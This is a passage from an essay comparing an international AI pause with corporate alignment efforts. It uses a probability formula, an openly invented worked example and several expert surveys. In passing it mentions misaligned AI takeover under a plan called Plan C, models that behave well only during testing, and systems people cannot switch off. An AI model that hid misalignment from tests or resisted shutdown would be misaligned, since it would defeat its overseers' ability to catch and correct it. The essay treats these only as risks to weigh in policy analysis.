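Labelling each plan with the will it needs makes it harder to call a treaty unrealistic while assuming, without saying so, that a company will be exceptionally responsible. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which presents a later version of Plan C based on ideas by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, explicitly assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months. The company would improve its systems until they could automate both AI research and safety work, then pause and spend most of its lead making them trustworthy enough to take over this work. Greenblatt and Larsen consider a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of this plan, and they expect real companies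 to behave much less reasonably.

Alek Westover compares "pause" and "align" more directly, in an essay that judges each strategy by how feasible it is and how much it would improve the future if it were carried out. Feasibility has two parts, getting people to adopt the strategy and carrying it out. To give alignment a fair chance, Westover imagines a national laboratory with vast resources, like the Manhattan Project. Westover concludes that alignment is easy to start but not effective enough, whereas a pause is difficult but achievable and would be effective.

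The questions are the same, but Westover is stricter about alignment when answering them. He judges alignment as it would probably happen in a race, with investors and ambition pushing researchers to cut corners, but judges a pause as a careful designer would want it. For example, Westover agrees that halting training while chips pile up would do more harm than good, and replies that an effective pause must not let chips pile up. Someone could equally say that an effective alignment programme must not cut corners.

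Surveys can cover many more measures. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI companies could take. One was a danger threshold, set by an outside body, that would trigger an immediate halt to development or deployment. About 97% of the experts considered it technically feasible, and 51–78%, depending on the type of risk, thought it would be effective. However, Uuk and colleagues had told them to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it. "Not feasible" meant only that the science or technology was not ready, so the 97% figure does not measure whether a company would stop.

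A newer survey considered whether measures could feasibly be adopted, and its ranking was very different. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts in early 2025 about 11 kinds of law and policy, including how feasible and desirable each was. Voluntary standards were among the most promising. Mandatory safety standards and mandatory audits were among the least promising, although outside audits before release had been one of the favourites in the 2024 survey. The panels and the wording differed, so we can't be sure why the results did, but the 2024 survey assumed that measures had already been adopted, which favours those that need a law.

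Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked European experts separately how likely and how desirable various developments were. Of those who answered, 86% wanted strong global AI governance by the end of the decade and 28% thought it likely. About half wanted severe restrictions on larger models within a few years, and nearly as many thought this unlikely. In a later round, 80% opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second, so the results largely omit companies' views of their own promises.

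In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts rate technical research areas from a list of 105 on importance and tractability. They defined tractability as whether $10 million could produce significant progress. Fixing the budget is a good way to make "a serious effort" mean the same thing for every strategy, and one could also ask what $10 million would do for treaty inspections.

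Legal scholars have also applied the economists' method of comparing real institutions. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) compare voluntary industry standards for AI with government regulation. They cite Demsetz's warning about unattainable ideals and look at how each arrangement is organised, whose expertise it uses, how fast it adapts and how well it works across borders. They prefer standards on all four counts but also discuss problems such as industry capture. They admit that a complete analysis would cover every combination of institutions.

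Mueller and Yoo's choice of headings slightly favors standards. Speed and international reach each get a heading, while the inability to compel an unwilling company is only one difficulty listed under another heading. They also expect good design and government support to make the weaknesses of standards manageable. Good design would improve regulation too, so a fair comparison has to assume it for both.

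*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) shows how to make such judgements easier to check. Rost asked the same six questions, drawn from political theory, about six arrangements, including the EU's AI Act and AI companies' voluntary promises. Each of the 36 answers gets one of four ratings, from strong to failing, with the evidence beside it. Rost also marks the borderline ratings and says what would disprove the overall pattern. One person did all the rating, but critics can at least dispute a particular answer instead of a general impression.

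### Three chances and two sizes

A numerical comparison can combine these ideas. For each strategy, someone estimates three chances:

- *A* is the chance that the people who must agree will adopt the strategy, given a serious effort by a named actor.
- *T* is the chance that everything it needs will be in place in time, given that they adopt it.
- *W* is the chance that it works, given that they adopt it and it is in place in time.

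Multiplied together, these give the strategy's feasibility. The six questions introduced at the start supply the evidence for each estimate. The comparison also needs the baseline risk *R*, the share of that risk that success would remove, *s*, and the risk that failure would add, *b*. Then

Net reduction in risk = R × A × T × W × s − (1 − A × T × W) × b.

The first part is the expected benefit and the second is the expected backfire.

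Each estimate has to mean the same thing for every strategy. Adoption, for instance, has to mean that the resources arrive. OpenAI announced that its Superalignment team would get a fifth of its chips but never fully delivered them, so by that definition it never fully adopted the plan. *T* has to be based on the same arrival date for superintelligence, unless the strategy itself changes that date.

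*R* should describe a clearly specified future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and defined "business as usual" as existing practices with no further AI-specific measures. On that assumption, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years from AI with dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic mitigations", their estimate was still above 10%, so they expected those measures to remove at most a little over half the risk.

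These figures can't be copied directly into a comparison of plans for superintelligence, because a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and one severe hurricane can cost that much. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the percentages summarise experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. But the survey shows how to ask about the same risk with and without a strategy, which gives both *R* and *s*.

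### The worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the baseline risk of catastrophe is 20%, success removes 80% of that risk (so *s* is 0.8), and failure adds half a percentage point. Suppose also that a US administration makes a serious effort to agree on a pause with China, and a leading company makes a serious effort at alignment.

| | Pause | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
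| A: adopted | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| T: in place in time | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| W: works | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Chance of success (A × T × W) | 0.049 | 0.108 |
| Expected benefit, in points | 0.78 | 1.73 |
| Expected backfire, in points | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Net reduction in risk, in points | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Alignment comes out ahead, although it fails about nine times in ten. The pause fails even more often, nearly always because nobody adopts it. The pause would do better than alignment if its *A* were above about 0.22. This threshold is more useful than the ranking because it replaces a vague argument about political realism with the question of whether a determined administration would have a one-in-ten or a one-in-four chance of getting a deal.

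Alignment falls behind the pause if its *W* drops below 0.18, its *T* below 0.14, or its *A* below 0.41. The last possibility is worth considering after what happened to the Superalignment team.

The baseline matters even though both strategies share it. With the other numbers unchanged, alignment is worth attempting only if *R* is above about 5%, and the pause only if *R* is above about 12%. Below those levels, the expected harm from backfiring outweighs the expected benefit.

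Shorter timelines also affect both strategies. Suppose someone accepts the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and lowers *T* to 0.2 for the pause and 0.1 for alignment. The pause then increases risk by about 0.3 points, and alignment reduces it by only 0.1. Lowering *T* for the pause alone would have made alignment look like the safe choice.

The formula counts every failure as equally harmful, which is too simple. A campaign that never gets its treaty may do less damage than a treaty that collapses. If a strategy that nobody adopts adds 0.1 points of risk and an adopted strategy that fails adds 1 point, the pause reduces risk by 0.6 points and alignment reduces it by 0.9. The gap narrows because the pause usually fails before anyone has tried it, while alignment usually fails after people have begun to rely on it. If Anton Leicht is right that campaigning for a moratorium itself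 does serious harm, the gap widens again.

### The same numbers used unfairly

The adviser in the opening example would look at the pause's *A* of 0.1, decide that the pause will never happen and count its benefit as zero. The adviser would then say that alignment, if it works, removes 16 of the 20 points of risk. Alignment would seem ahead by 16 points, when its real advantage is about one point.

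The adviser has picked the better strategy in this case, but the same mistake could lead to the wrong choice if circumstances changed. Suppose relations with China improve and the pause's *A* rises to 0.3. The pause would now reduce risk by 1.9 points, more than alignment's 1.3. The adviser would still be comparing an unlikely treaty with a successful alignment programme, and so would still recommend alignment.

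The campaigner for a halt can misuse the numbers just as easily, by crediting the pause with all 16 points and pointing out that alignment has only a 12% chance of working even if a company adopts it. The 12% is correct, and the corresponding figure for the pause is 49%, so the campaigner has a good argument that a pause would be the better strategy if it were adopted. But the campaigner has left out how hard it is to get a pause adopted, so the argument doesn't show that it is the better strategy to rely on.

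*Against Coercion* (2026) judges *A* for an immediate freeze. It says that such a freeze would be the safest choice in the abstract if it were permanent and universal, but that there is "virtually no chance" governments would choose one voluntarily. This may well be right. The paper then proposes a kind of social contract with AI systems. To compare the two, a reader needs to know how likely the same rival governments would be to adopt that contract.

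### When one strategy helps another

So far the example has treated the strategies as rivals, but a pause could give alignment researchers more time. If it raised alignment's *T* from 0.3 to 0.8, alignment's chance of success would rise from 0.108 to 0.288. Alignment would then reduce risk by a net 4.3 points or so, instead of 1.3.

Nora Belrose expected alignment research to get worse during a pause. Westover partly agrees, and values a pause for the time it gives to diplomacy rather than to alignment. In the example, with *T* at 0.8, alignment still does better with a pause than without one as long as its *W* stays above 0.15, so research quality could fall by more than half before the extra time stopped being worthwhile. If the necessary experiments were impossible on permitted models, *W* could fall below 0.15.

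Adding this benefit to the pause's original score would count it twice if success for a pause already means that researchers use the time to solve alignment, because the 80% reduction in risk then includes their work. Suppose instead that the pause's only benefit is the extra time for alignment. Its chance of holding is 0.049, so the expected gain is about 0.15 points, less than the expected backfire of 0.48. Such a pause would need an *A* of about 0.3 to break even. People who value a pause only for the time it buys alignment should therefore worry more about political feasibility than people who think it would prevent disaster by itself.

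How much a pause helps also depends on how the chance of solving alignment rises over time. If the first few months are the most valuable, a short pause by one company might achieve much of what a treaty would. If researchers need years before anything works, a short pause could use up a company's lead with almost no benefit. Participants in one online discussion of slowdowns thought much of their disagreement was about the shape of this curve.

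The extra time from a moratorium could also help with other problems. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* lists several that would remain even if researchers learned to align superintelligence, including misuse, mass unemployment and the use of AI to seize power. This is a reason to give alignment a lower *s* than a pause. If alignment's *s* is 0.5 instead of 0.8, its net reduction falls from 1.3 points to 0.6. But a moratorium wouldn't solve these problems either unless people used the time well.

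Parts of Plan C could also help a later pause. The Plan C roadmap proposes using AI systems to design better inspection hardware, search for secret projects and show governments how dangerous the systems are, which could raise both the *A* and the *T* of a pause. The roadmap also suggests buying time by using weapons research to extend the leader's advantage, but that would probably make a rival less willing to sign any agreement.

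### Objections to using one standard

**Calling a strategy infeasible can make it infeasible.** If each government expects the other to refuse a treaty, neither will work on one, and the low estimate of *A* will prove correct. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that weigh the danger of an uncontrolled superintelligence against the harm of losing the race. Pausing becomes the better choice above a certain level of risk, but the leading country may reach that level while the one behind still gains by racing. *A* therefore depends on what governments believe, including what they believe about each other.

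In the worked example, *A* could be 0.1 if both governments expect refusal and 0.3 if both expect cooperation. Either forecast would prove accurate if everyone believed it, and the choice between them determines which strategy ranks higher. Forecasters can solve this by stating what their estimate assumes. "0.1 if leaders expect each other to refuse" is more informative than "0.1" and less likely to discourage cooperation.

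Westover defends hopeful language about regulation on the grounds that belief can be self-fulfilling. But confidence mostly affects *A*, and it will not by itself build monitoring devices or make them hard to deceive. Likewise, confidence in alignment attracts money and researchers but does not make a method work. Anyone who asks critics of a treaty to be careful what they say should therefore ask the same of critics of alignment.

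Groups of experts may also make each other more pessimistic. Romanosky and colleagues found that their panel grew more sceptical about most options over three rounds. The experts may have learned from one another's arguments or conformed to the group's mood.

The numbers are guesses, and some will remain so for a long time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that there can be no decisive evidence about how hard it is to align very capable systems until such systems exist. Even people who work closely together disagree. Greenblatt put the risk of takeover under Plan A at 7%, while Lifland put it at 28% for the similar plan in *AI 2040*.

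Ranges show uncertainty better than single figures. If the pause's *A* could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3, its effect lies between a 0.1-point increase in risk and a 1.9-point reduction. If alignment's *W* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, alignment reduces risk by 0.4 to 2.2 points. These ranges overlap so much that nobody should claim to know which strategy is better. But people who refuse to use numbers are still guessing. Saying "Governments will never agree" amounts to setting *A* at zero, which is a more extreme guess than 0.05 and harder to correct.

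Decimals can make weak evidence look strong. Where people can't defend even a wide range, a few ratings with reasons attached may work better, as Rost and the climate researchers used. People should also write down their estimates before they see the result, since it is easy to adjust six uncertain numbers until the preferred strategy wins.

**Individuals and governments face different choices.** A single researcher cannot adopt a treaty or an alignment programme, so their choice depends on how much their work would change one of the numbers. In the worked example, raising the pause's *A* from 0.10 to 0.12 reduces risk by a further 0.16 points, while raising alignment's *W* from 0.40 to 0.42 reduces it by 0.09 points. Somebody who could do either with equal effort would do more good by working on the pause, even though alignment ranks higher overall. A talented engineer with no interest in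 politics might still do more good in alignment.

A commenter on *the problem*, an online essay about the danger from superintelligence, compared two strategies. One is to improve the odds in futures where people have a few years to work with AI systems of roughly human ability, and the other is to steer towards futures with a pause. The commenter doubted that anyone could be very confident about which was better.

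Governments can pursue several strategies at once, and *A* depends partly on what they choose. A president needs to estimate how likely China and Congress are to agree if the White House tries. An investor deciding whether to fund a company also needs to forecast what the president will do. Two people can therefore give different values of *A* without either being biased, as long as each says whose effort they are assuming.

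**Strategies that could fail irreversibly may need stricter proof.** People might never recover control from a superintelligence, whereas they can revise a bad regulation. Westover would let a single cautious organisation build superhuman general AI only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was at most 3%. This kind of rule is sensible for a developer who can wait, because one who is unsure can hold off building the system and keep testing.

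A risk limit is less helpful for choosing between strategies, because every option may fail to meet it, as with the nuclear safety standard and the draft treaty. In the worked example, even a strategy that succeeds leaves 4 points of risk, so both strategies and the baseline would exceed a 3% limit.

The objection does show that ranking strategies against each other can make the best of a bad set seem acceptable. One AI safety researcher admitted losing sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of AI takeover was, partly from spending so much time arguing with people whose estimates were higher. In the example, alignment reduces the risk from 20% to 18.7%. Someone who reports only that it "won" leaves out that the danger is nearly as large as before, and that finding a better strategy may be worth more than choosing between these two.

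The formula can account for irreversible harm through a larger *b*, the backfire term. If a failed alignment programme leads people to trust a system they cannot switch off, while a failed treaty leaves time to try again, alignment should have the larger *b*. Raising it from 0.5 to about 1.6 points would leave alignment doing no better than the pause. But Belrose feared that enforcing a worldwide pause could produce a lasting tyranny, and anyone who shares that fear should give the pause a larger *b* too.

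### Different answers and different questions

Strategies can get different scores under a symmetric standard. For example, it is reasonable to give a treaty a lower *A* than alignment research, because a treaty needs the consent of rival governments and alignment research can begin without it. The comparison becomes unfair when someone changes the question partway through. The following table gives an example of a fair difference and an unfair change of question for each quantity in the formula.

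| Quantity | A justified difference in the answers | An unjustified difference in the questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | A treaty needs rivals to agree, and research can start in one company | Counting a rival's refusal to sign a treaty, but not a rival's refusal to use an alignment method |
| T | Inspectors can already use some existing tools, and nobody has a method for aligning superintelligence | Giving a treaty until the next election and alignment as long as it takes |
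| W | Cheats can hide small clusters of chips more easily than large data centres | Requiring inspectors to catch every cheat, but safety tests to catch only most misaligned models |
| s | A temporary pause may only postpone some of the danger | Crediting alignment with preventing misuse, but not asking what happens after a pause |
| b | A pause can let unused chips build up | Counting the damage from a collapsed treaty, but not from false confidence in a safety test |
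| R | None, because every strategy starts from the same baseline | Comparing a pause with a future that goes well, and alignment with one that goes badly |

Some differences are hard to classify. Mueller and Yoo's headings, for example, apply equally to standards and regulation, but the choice of headings can still favour one. It would help if supporters of each side proposed questions before anyone answered them, since each side will probably notice what the other has left out.

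A quick check is to rewrite an objection to one strategy as an objection to another. For example, the worry that countries will cheat on a treaty becomes the worry that models will behave well only during testing. The objection that a pause would let chips accumulate has no close counterpart for alignment research done alongside ordinary development, so it is fair to count it against the pause alone.
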